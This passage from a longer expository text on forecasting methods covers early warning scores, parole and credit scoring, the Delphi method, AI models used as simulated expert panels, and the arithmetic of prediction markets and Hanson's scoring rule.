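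The case for a national score in 2012 rested partly on the variety of charts in use, since a nurse or doctor who changed hospitals had to learn a new one. It also rested on better evidence of accuracy. Gary Smith and colleagues tested the national score on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 admissions. Its area under the curve for predicting death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care admission within a day was 0.87, higher than that of 33 older scores. Researchers had used the same records to build the score's immediate predecessor, so the figure is probably too high. The study also did not show that fewer patients died on wards using the score.

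NHS England required hospitals and ambulance services to adopt a revised version of the National Early Warning Score, published in December 2017, by March 2019. A 2021 Cochrane review of four randomised trials and seven other studies found low-certainty evidence that warning and rapid response systems made little or no difference to deaths. The score may help and the trials may have been too weak to detect it, since staff at comparison hospitals also watch for deterioration. Requiring every hospital in England to use the score also removes the obvious comparison group, hospitals that don't use it.

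The institutional lag for the National Early Warning Score can't be calculated, because nobody has established when the score first matched the judgement of experienced nurses. There was far stronger evidence that the Ottawa ankle rules changed care, and they spread in Canada and Britain without any health service having to order their use. But a national order put a single early warning score on nearly every English ward within a few years, while publication never brought the ankle rules into such wide use in the United States or France.

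### How many published models anyone uses

These are the successes, at least in terms of use. Stiell and colleagues wrote in their report on the neck trial that most decision rules are never used, and blamed inadequate testing. The supply has since grown enormously. Banafsheh Arshi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that researchers had published about 250,000 articles developing clinical prediction models, which include scores and decision rules. No hospital could use more than a small fraction of these models, and many are meant for the same decision.

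A low share of models in use is therefore poor evidence that medicine is slow to adopt them. A model that nobody has tested on new patients should not be used in care, and most of the delay for such a model is readiness lag. Researchers waste effort earlier, when they build another model instead of testing one that exists. The neck rule needed studies of more than 17,000 patients before its trial could begin, and the trial enrolled another 11,824.

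## Statistical scoring in parole and lending

Parole boards and lenders both have to judge whether someone will keep to an agreement. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, researchers offered them nearly the same decision aid, a score calculated by adding up points. Illinois was scoring prisoners by 1933, about 25 years before shops began scoring customers. But Illinois was the only state with a parole score until the 1960s, while most large American lenders had scoring systems by the end of the 1970s.

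### How a points score works

The makers of a points score start with past cases whose outcomes they know. They list factors that seem to go with good or bad outcomes, give each a weight, and add up the weights that apply to each person:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if a factor applies and 0 if not, and w is its weight. They then group the past cases by total and calculate the failure rate at each total. That rate becomes the forecast for the next person with the same total.

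Lloyd Ohlin, a sociologist who worked for the Illinois prisons, explained their version in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Selection for Parole* (1951). It had 12 factors, among them type of offence, work record and how often the family wrote or visited. Each counted as +1, 0 or −1. Of 4,941 men who left two groups of Illinois prisons on parole between 1940 and 1945, 28% broke its terms, but the rate varied greatly with the score:

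| Score | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 3% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 0 | 29% |
| −2 | 46% |
| −3 or −4 | 56% |
| −5 or −6 | 75% |

One of Ohlin's examples was a man serving life for a 1921 robbery in which an accomplice shot a filling station attendant. Five factors were in his favour, including a family that had kept in close touch for two decades, and seven were neutral. His score was 5, so his expected violation rate was 3%. The board released him in 1943 and he completed his parole. A man with two favourable factors, six unfavourable ones and four neutral ones would score −4 and have an expected violation rate of 56%.

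### The sociologist-actuaries of Illinois

The Illinois score came out of a scandal. In 1926, prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police then found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles (Stevenson and Cox, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, 2026). The governor appointed a commission, and one of its members, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, studied the records of 3,000 parolees.

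Burgess scored each man on 21 factors, giving one point for every factor on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints Burgess's table for 1,000 of the men. Of those with 16 points or more, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. Burgess also compared his method with the forecasts of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at identifying men who would succeed and much worse at identifying men who would fail.

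From 1933 the state employed a "sociologist-actuary" at each major prison, often a former student of Burgess. He interviewed every applicant before the hearing and gave the board a report with the score, the expected violation rate and a summary of the man's life. The report was advisory. Ohlin compared the board to an insurance underwriter, who consults a table of death rates but also looks for anything unusual about the applicant.

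Other states had some reason to delay adopting such tables. Schuessler's review of the research described a test that compared 22 published tables with simply predicting the more common outcome for everyone. If 28% of parolees violate, predicting success for all of them produces 28 errors per 100. The tables reduced such errors by only 16% on average, which would leave between 23 and 24 in this example. The Illinois figures show why the gain was small. The table changes the yes-or-no forecast only for men scoring −3 or lower, because every other group is more likely to succeed than fail.

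The tables also went out of date. A researcher who scored federal prisoners found that violation rates followed an orderly pattern in one year and an erratic one in the next six months. Illinois's 1938 table overestimated violations among men paroled in 1939 and 1940 by about 13 percentage points on average, because parolees at every score were violating less often than before. Ohlin remedied this by adjusting the table each year using violations in the first year of parole.

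These were real faults, but none of the tests compared the tables with the parole boards themselves. If a board also could not beat the crude forecast, even a modest table would have helped it. The comparison would have been difficult because a board never finds out how the men it refused would have behaved. Burgess's test against the psychiatrists came closest, but he had built his table from parolees whose outcomes he already knew, which made it look more accurate than it was. Parole scoring therefore has a demonstration date of 1928 but no firm parity date.

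### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which formulas and experts had forecast the same thing, such as success in training or a return to crime. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more so. Meehl argued that experts may notice things no formula contains, but they weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, while a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts.

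Meehl also supplied the best-known objection to his own view. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would overrule the formula. The objection is sound, and it is why Ohlin wanted a board to review each score. Meehl and his later co-authors replied that such clear exceptions are rare, and that experts who are free to overrule a formula also do so for many weaker reasons, which makes them less accurate overall. An institution can find out whether allowing a given kind of exception improves forecasts by recording each one and its outcome.

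*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) found that the weights in a formula hardly matter. In one example, people's forecasts of graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that put the same facts on a common scale and added them with equal weights reached 0.60. Weights fitted statistically to half of the students reached 0.57 when tested on the other half. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts to look at but poor at combining them. George Vold had found the same result in parole research in 1931, when he scored 1,192 Minnesota parolees with and without weights and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92. An institution with good records could therefore have built a usable score without a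 statistician or a computer.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), the largest count of studies comparing formulas with experts, is a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Most of the rest were close to ties. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, a problem for parole boards, whose main source of independent information was often a short interview.

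The evidence that formulas match experts is stronger than the evidence that they outperform them. These results are averages over many tasks, so they cannot show whether a particular parole table beat a particular board. Where a formula only matches an expert, the cheaper method has the advantage, and the difference in cost depends on the number of cases.

### Lenders

Lenders traditionally judged applicants by the "three C's" of character, capacity and capital, which David Durand lists in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (1941). Durand compared samples of good and bad loans to find which borrower traits distinguished them. Steady employment and a bank account were associated with repayment, as lenders would have guessed. Women were better risks than men, which surprised several credit executives. Income made no difference in most of the cash loan samples.

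He combined the factors into rating formulas but advised against relying on them. They left out character and past payment because he had no data on them, and only trained mathematicians could follow how he had derived them. He had also worked from loans that lenders had already approved, so the formulas could only identify further bad risks among people who had passed the first inspection. Parole tables had the same defect. A lender can correct it by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who pays. The lender loses money on some of these loans, whereas a parole board that released prisoners it thought dangerous would endanger the public.

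The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to sell credit-scoring systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Scores* credits the company with the first such system, which is accurate if it means the first commercial product. Parole scoring had no equivalent company with an interest in persuading sceptical customers.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), shops and finance companies adopted scoring from the late 1950s, and most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers had it by the end of the 1970s. Developing a system was expensive, but scoring a few million applications cost little more than scoring a few hundred. Scoring also let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, whereas a loan officer often rejected an applicant at the first failure in a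 series of hurdles.

Modern credit scorers usually choose weights by logistic regression, which fits this equation:

ln(chance of repaying / chance of defaulting) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a loan turns out well, so each point a borrower gains multiplies those odds by a fixed amount. A typical model has eight to fifteen factors. The makers then convert the result to a convenient scale, such as 300 to 850 for the usual FICO score, named after Fair, Isaac and Company.

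The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The regulation implementing the act allows lenders to use age in a scoring system only if the system is empirically derived and "demonstrably and statistically sound". This gave lenders who used scoring an official standard to meet and a defence if an applicant complained.

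Until the 1980s each lender built a score from its own customers' records. Credit bureaus then consolidated into national agencies, which made general scores possible. A general bankruptcy score appeared in 1987, and the general-purpose FICO score followed in 1989. According to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, in July 1995 Freddie Mac, one of the two big agencies that buy home loans from lenders, asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual reviews and to examine low scorers most closely. Fannie Mae, the other agency, made a similar recommendation, so mortgage lenders who wanted to sell their loans had a strong incentive to comply.

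### The federal parole score and its successors

The US Board of Parole, which decided on the release of federal prisoners, began a pilot scheme in October 1972. Hoffman and Beck (1976), in *Salient Factor Score Validation*, date full adoption of its Salient Factor Score to October 1973, 45 years after Burgess's study. The board's research staff built the score from the records of prisoners released in 1970 and tested it on others before the board adopted it.

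The parole score was meant less to improve forecasts than to make decisions consistent. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* describes it as part of an effort to structure the parole board's discretion. Examiners used a chart with rows for the severity of the crime and columns for four risk levels, which gave a range of months to serve. They had to give reasons to go outside the range, so the scheme counts as binding rather than advisory use. Hoffman and Beck (1974) describe the original nine items in *Parole Decision-Making*. They left out some items that predicted well but seemed unjust, such as arrests that had not led to a conviction.

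Congress later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987, but risk scores kept spreading. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments* (2013) describes newer tools that consider things a prisoner can change, such as attitudes, as well as fixed ones such as criminal history. Stevenson and Cox count more than 1,000 counties that use risk scores in bail decisions and at least 27 states that use them in sentencing. Most parole authorities now have guidelines or a risk tool, though *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) describes these as advisory only.

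Using scores only as advice has limited their benefits. One simulation suggested that bail scores could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. Studies of scores in actual use have not found effects that large, partly, according to Stevenson and Cox, because judges do not always follow the recommendations. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overruled high scores for young defendants. Young people do reoffend more, so overruling the scores was a forecasting mistake. But many judges consider young people less blameworthy, and a score that predicts only crime does not account for this. Laboratory studies of distrust in algorithms cannot show whether such a judge doubts the forecast or thinks something else matters more.

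### Disputes over fairness

Early parole scores used race openly. Burgess included race and nationality among his factors, and Clark Tibbitts built a score in 1931 that counted being Black against a prisoner. Modern tools leave race out but keep factors that correlate with it, such as past arrests and employment.

The best-known modern dispute began in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new charge within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk but only 23% of white defendants. The company that sold it replied that the ratings predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Of those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

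Both were right. Suppose that in each of two groups 60% of people rated high risk reoffend, and 30% of those rated low risk.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Reoffend | 480 | 390 |
| Do not reoffend | 520 | 610 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| The same, as a share of all who do not reoffend | 46% | 20% |

A high rating means the same in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to receive one as a harmless person in group B. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that this is unavoidable in general. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be equally reliable for both and also make both kinds of error equally often in each, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more. The company's defence also has a weak point. The data record new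 charges, not new crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will look riskier than they are.

Other critics object to prediction itself. Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007), in Moskos's summary, argues that prediction undermines crime prevention, distorts the racial make-up of prisons and biases people's idea of just punishment. The usual reply is that a parole board without a score also holds people for what they might do, based on hunches nobody can check. This reply is strong for parole, where prediction was already the board's job, but weaker for sentencing, where a judge could base the punishment on the crime alone.

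For a study of credit scoring ordered by Congress, the Federal Reserve matched 301,536 credit records to Social Security data on race, sex and age. Black and Hispanic borrowers had lower scores on average than white and Asian borrowers, but within every group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on payments. When the researchers rebuilt their model on a single racial group, so that no factor could stand in for race, the scores barely changed. Length of credit history, however, partly stood in for age. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, and Black borrowers on average repaid less well than others with the same score. The researchers lacked data on wealth and employment that might have explained the gap.

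These results are stronger evidence against the charge that credit scores are a proxy for race than against the complaint about unequal outcomes. Even an accurate score passes on the effects of unequal wealth and work. Scoring also requires a credit record, and the most widely used models could not score nearly 45 million consumers, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Updated Credit Scoring and the Mortgage Market* (2017). Critics also objected to the secrecy of scores. Fannie Mae complained in March 2000 that the FICO score was "too opaque", according to the *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005*, and that May the California Senate voted 32 to 1 to make lenders disclose scores to consumers. Lenders had by then relied on scoring for two decades, so none of these criticisms can have delayed its adoption.

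### Volume, losses or law

| | Parole | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| First published score | 1928 | 1941 |
| First routine use | 1933, Illinois | late 1950s, shops and finance companies |
| Wider use | 1973, federal board; most boards by 2017 | most large lenders by the end of the 1970s |
| Usual status | advisory | often binding |

Statistical scoring was developed later for lending than for parole, but lenders adopted it faster. Legal protection cannot be why lenders began scoring, because they had been doing it for over 15 years when Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. The protection may have led slower lenders to adopt scoring sooner. In parole, concern about unexplained decisions helped to bring scoring in, but only four decades after it became feasible.

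Measurable losses explain more of the difference between lending and parole. A lender sees missed payments within months and loses the money itself. Illinois carefully recorded its parole failures, so its board had measurements too. But a parolee who commits a crime gets into the newspapers, while keeping a man in prison needlessly has no consequences for the board. A board judged this way gains little from a better forecast and may prefer to refuse parole to more people.

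The volume of decisions seems to be the best single explanation. The two Illinois prison groups paroled 17,097 men between 1925 and 1945, or about 16 a week, and a board can discuss that many cases. Fair Isaac told the Federal Reserve that its scores are used in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year. More decisions also produce more data. Ohlin thought a state needed at least 1,000 past cases to build a table, and a small state would take years to collect them. A large lender could easily find the 1,500 bad loans that scorers traditionally want.

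The strongest evidence that volume mattered comes from within lending. Lenders still rely on human judgement for multimillion-dollar loans to large companies, although losses on these loans are the easiest to see and the most painful. Such loans are few and unlike one another, so a formula would save little work and there would be little data to base it on. Bail courts, which see far more people than parole boards do, also adopted points scales earlier than most boards did. A New York project began using one in 1961 to recommend which defendants to release without bail, though its designers chose the weights by judgement. These comparisons cannot fully separate volume from the other causes, since lenders also had competitors, a company selling them scores and no voters to answer to.

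## The Delphi method

The Delphi method collects estimates from a panel of experts who do not meet, in place of the usual committee discussion. It is meant for questions with no past cases, which planners often have to answer, such as when a technology will arrive or how much damage a new weapon would do. Lenders and parole boards could build scores because they had files of past cases. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the method around 1950, and it stayed secret for about a decade. Institutions then adopted it within a few years, before anyone had good evidence that it improved their forecasts.

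### The procedure

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, explain why RAND avoided open discussion. People are unwilling to abandon opinions they have stated in public, and a persuasive speaker can sway the rest. A typical Delphi goes like this:

1. Each expert answers the question alone, usually with reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone the median answer and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers.
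3. They ask anyone outside that range to defend the answer or change it, and they pass the reasons on without names.
4. Everyone answers again.
5. The organisers stop and take the median or average of the last answers as the group's view.

The original method had no rule for when to stop, according to Shape of Code's *Delphi and group estimation* (2021). Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, and others continue until the answers agree closely enough or stop changing.

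RAND reported its first experiment in November 1951. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima type the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms output. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists them as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* gives the medians for the first and last of the five rounds:

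| | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Round 5 | 167 | 276 | 360 |

The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end. The expert who began at 5,000 finished at 360 or less. Nobody could tell whether 276 was nearer the truth than 200, so the experiment showed only that the procedure brings experts' estimates closer together.

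Panellists may converge because they learn from one another's arguments, or for worse reasons. For example, only outliers have to justify their answers, so a busy panellist can avoid the extra work by moving toward the middle.

### Secrecy, then a rush

The two delays in Delphi's history had different causes, and the first was secrecy. RAND published an abridged report in 1962, and *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) was the first journal article. No outside institution could have adopted the method during the 12 years of secrecy.

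The delay after publication was much shorter. For their 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels each answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, forecasting up to 50 years ahead on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and future weapons.

Other organizations soon copied the study. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports that by 1969 public agencies were using Delphi for education, health and urban planning. Helmer and the computer scientist Paul Baran left RAND and in 1968 founded the Institute for the Future with Gordon, partly to improve Delphi studies. This gave Delphi an organization with an interest in promoting it, as Fair Isaac had in promoting credit scoring. The CIA produced *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* in August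 1971. Japan's government began its national Delphi surveys of science and technology at about the same time, and Britain's government ran one in the 1990s. The quickest institutions were therefore using Delphi regularly about six to eight years after its open publication.

Institutions adopted Delphi quickly partly because it is cheap. The 1964 study took a year, but it needed little more than questionnaires, postage and a patient panel. Weather services had to wait for balloons and computers, and MYCIN would have needed terminals on the wards.

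Delphi also leaves everyone's authority intact. Experts give their judgement, and the result goes to an official who may ignore it, whereas a parole table competes with the parole board's own judgement. Delphi's users therefore had no reason to resist it, especially since they were consulting the same people a committee would have.

Finally, hardly anyone scored Delphi's forecasts. RAND had earlier experimented with combining the tips of horse-racing experts, which it could check within a day, but a forecast for the year 2000 could not be checked for decades. Britain's weather forecasters could compare the computer's chart with their own every morning, and that record helped the computer gain acceptance once its charts were good. Delphi had no comparable record to help or harm its adoption.

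### Sackman's critique

RAND itself published the harshest assessment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 of the several hundred Delphi studies then in existence and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected that organisers chose experts unsystematically, that experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable answers, that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that group suggestion produced what organisers called consensus. His main objection was that hardly anyone had linked the answers to facts that could prove them wrong. He recommended that governments and companies drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its validity.

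Gordon and Helmer had anticipated much of this criticism. They claimed no reliability for their predictions, and argued that the same objections apply more strongly to less systematic uses of intuition. Planners will guess about the distant future anyway, so the predictions should be compared with casual guesses. Helmer made a related defence in IIASA's *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, after what he called a slight disenchantment with such studies. He argued that a forecast is useful if it helps people distinguish genuine uncertainty from uncertainty they could remove.

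Their defence is partly reasonable, because Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with rival techniques and described his verdict on most of the existing studies as suggested but not proven. But they also concede his main point, because a method that is better than a casual guess in principle still has to be shown to be better in practice. According to *When there is Confusion and Conflicts*, some later defenders blamed poor forecasts on faulty application, but if every failure counts as misuse, no result can count against the method.

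### Delphi against averages and committees

Dalkey's experiments at RAND in the 1960s used questions whose answers the researchers could look up in an almanac. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, then tried real predictions. Eight groups of about 20 students and graduates answered 40 short-range questions in two rounds, and the procedure did at least as well as it had on almanac questions. These tests provide little evidence about how well panels of specialists forecast 30 years ahead.

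Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, collected the studies that had compared Delphi with other ways of using a group:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate individual estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion group | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging, a split as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 80 tries. For a 5 to 1 split, the chance is more than one in five. The evidence is therefore weaker for the comparison with ordinary committees, which matters more for adoption because Delphi replaced them. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Their paper appeared with *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which says that validation studies are few and often leave out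 the relevant conditions.

Routine use of Delphi began about 1970, so taking 1999 as the parity date gives an institutional lag of roughly minus 30 years. This overstates the gap in one respect, because the studies in the review had been accumulating for decades, but may understate it in another, because few if any of those studies were fair tests under working conditions. Delphi seems to be at least as good as what it replaced, but its adopters could not have known this at the time.

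### Checking the old forecasts

The 1964 study is now old enough to check. For each development, the panellists gave the probability that it would happen in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought it had an even chance. These are the medians for three of the 49 developments on the science panel's list, with the interquartile range in brackets:

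| | Second questionnaire | Third questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) |
| Drugs that control personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | agreed, not asked again |

The median forecast date for personality drugs moved 50 years between questionnaires. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed, so they could not say how much of the shift came from experts learning from one another.

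The forecast for hereditary defects looks accurate. Doctors ran the first gene therapy trial in 1990, and European regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2012. Both dates fall inside the forecast's range, although a 26-year range made that likely. Gordon and Helmer also announced a consensus that reliable weather forecasts would come in more than 5 but less than 35 years. Whether that was right depends on what "reliable" means. By the mid-1970s American computers were forecasting pressure patterns well, but their rain forecasts had stopped improving.

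Another panel put the chance of a major war at 10% within 10 years and 25% within 25 years. No such war had occurred by 1989, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast, but a single outcome cannot show whether the 25% estimate was accurate. Assessing the accuracy of probability estimates requires many forecasts with clear outcomes, such as those made on prediction markets and in some intelligence agencies.

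### Consensus in medicine

Health researchers took up Delphi for questions on which trials were lacking or inconclusive. In the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a version for deciding when a medical procedure is appropriate. Typically nine experts rate the procedure for each kind of patient from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They rate alone, meet to discuss the results, then rate again privately. The procedure is considered appropriate if the median is 7 or more and the panel does not seriously disagree. Serious disagreement could mean, for example, that three members rate it 7 or above and three rate it 3 or below. RAND's original method was designed to avoid this kind of face-to-face meeting.

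Guideline writers now use Delphi to agree on recommendations, and they often treat the agreement as a kind of evidence, as *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* observes. *US primary care in 2029*, a Delphi survey on machine learning, justifies the method by claiming that Delphi polls predict more accurately than other forecasting methods, but Rowe and Wright's review does not support that claim. A panel's consensus statement usually faces no later test, whereas doctors tried the Ottawa ankle rules on new patients and could have found that they failed.

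The reporting of Delphi studies has improved more than their validation. Many studies had no formal definition of consensus, so organisers could decide afterwards whether the panel had reached it. The EQUATOR network, which promotes good reporting of health research, now recommends a reporting framework for Delphi studies. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes a plan for a new reporting standard for research with language models. The project will choose the standard's items through a Delphi study that follows the recommended framework. Standards like these let readers see how a panel reached agreement, but they don't show whether the panel's conclusions were correct.

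### Language models as panellists and moderators

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round Delphi study still takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Several groups have therefore tried replacing the panel with language models, which answer in minutes.

A panel simulated by a language model reaches agreement easily. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, used AI to repeat a medical Delphi in which 24 experts had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions about AI in pathology. Llama 3, on its least random setting, reached consensus on all 180. Its "panel" was one model answering each question five times, so the result measures how consistently the model repeats itself. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn against treating this consensus as a sign of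 validity.

Forecasts with known outcomes are a better test. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three AI models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They scored the groups by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When three different models had the same information, the score improved from 0.501 to 0.481, about 4%, which is roughly equivalent to raising the probability on the right answer from 61% to 62% on every question. Three copies of one model did not improve and may have got slightly worse. The gain was the only statistically significant one in four comparisons, so even this small benefit is uncertain.

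Lorenz and Fritz gave five simulated experts different backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. They first asked the panels to predict how often an AI agent would succeed on hacking tests, given other agents' results. The two leading models they used were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. This shows that the models can estimate well from good evidence, but the result does not test the Delphi method because these panels answered only once.

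They then ran two rounds to compare the simulated panels with human ones. Two human panels' estimates of the chance that criminals with AI help could build working malware differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. The simulated panels' median estimate of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm, and the human one was 120 mm. Feedback between rounds cut the average difference between simulated experts on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4, so most of the variety in such a panel comes from the choice of models.

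That finding is a problem for panels like the one in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which used 50 simulated experts, all running on one small OpenAI model, to help judge arguments that an AI system is safe. Copies of one model with different job titles provide something much closer to one opinion than to fifty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls simulated experts promising but says that nobody has worked out how to calibrate them against reality. Groups of human experts disagree so much on these risks that matching one group's estimates proves little about a simulated panel's accuracy.

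Other researchers keep the human panel and use AI to do the organisers' work. Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, randomly split 50 panellists into two groups, which voted on the same 28 statements about RNA medicines. A statement passed if 75% of the group agreed with it. People rewrote the failed statements for one group, while for the other a set of AI programs rewrote them and two researchers checked the results.

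| | People rewrote | AI rewrote |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round 1 | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed in round 2 | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Failed statements rescued | 6 of 8 | 11 of 15 |

The AI's rewrites brought almost the same share of failed statements to consensus as people's rewrites did. The first row is more troubling for Delphi in general. Before anyone had rewritten a statement, two panels of 25, drawn at random from the same 50 people, differed by a quarter of the list in how many statements had expert consensus. Nello and colleagues did not measure how much time or money the AI saved.

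## Prediction markets

A prediction market collects people's judgements about the future by letting them bet against one another. Like a Delphi panel, it can handle questions that have no records of past cases, but most of its questions have an answer within days or months, so researchers can check the forecasts. Several large companies ran internal markets that forecast better than their own experts, and then closed them. Public markets operated for three decades with uncertain legal status and then grew very fast, mainly as a way to bet on sport.

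### Why a price can be read as a probability

The basic contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to get back 70 cents on average, so buying looks profitable. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% would rather sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the money on the two sides balances. People therefore read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

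A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. Buying a contract ties up money until the event, so if interest rates are 4% and the exchange pays no interest, a contract that pays $1 for something certain to happen in two years is worth only about 92 cents now. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006 that the price also depends on how much each side can afford to bet, so it need not equal the traders' average belief. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that under realistic assumptions the two are usually close.

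Traders sometimes know things that official forecasters miss. In *Prediction markets*, Collins cites a 1984 study in which orange juice futures prices often predicted Florida's weather better than meteorologists did.

### Hanson's scoring rule

An ordinary exchange needs a buyer and a seller who want to trade at about the same time. A presidential election attracts plenty of both, but perhaps a dozen people know anything about next month's sales of one printer, and they may never be trading at the same moment.

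The economist Robin Hanson designed a way round this, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out in detail. A sponsor puts up some money, and a computer program uses it to trade with anyone at any time. The program works out its prices from a cost function:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of shares that traders hold in the first and second outcomes, and b is a number the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of e^(q/b) over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1.

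A yes-or-no question opens with b = 100 and no shares sold, so both prices are 0.5 and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. An analyst thinks the chance of "yes" is 60%, so she buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.6. That happens when e^(q/100) is 1.5, so she needs 100 ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares. C is now 100 ln 2.5, or 91.6, and she has paid about $22.30. She stops there because the next share would cost more than 60 cents, which is more than she thinks it is worth.

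The same arithmetic gives the cost of larger moves:

| Price moved from 0.5 to | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.5 | $22.3 | $18.2 |
| 0.7 | 84.7 | $51.1 | $33.6 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | $160.9 | $58.8 |
| 0.99 | 459.5 | $391.2 | $68.3 |

The profit approaches but never exceeds 100 ln 2, or about $69.30. The sponsor can lose no more than this, however many people trade, because each trader earns money only for improving on the previous trader's price and pays for making it worse. Hanson could therefore say that a group of traders costs the sponsor no more than a single trader.

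One informed person can produce a useful price, since the program is always available to trade. The sponsor sets b, which determines how much that person can earn. With b = 1,000, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6 means buying 405 shares for $223, and the sponsor could lose up to $693.

### Polls, printers and car sales

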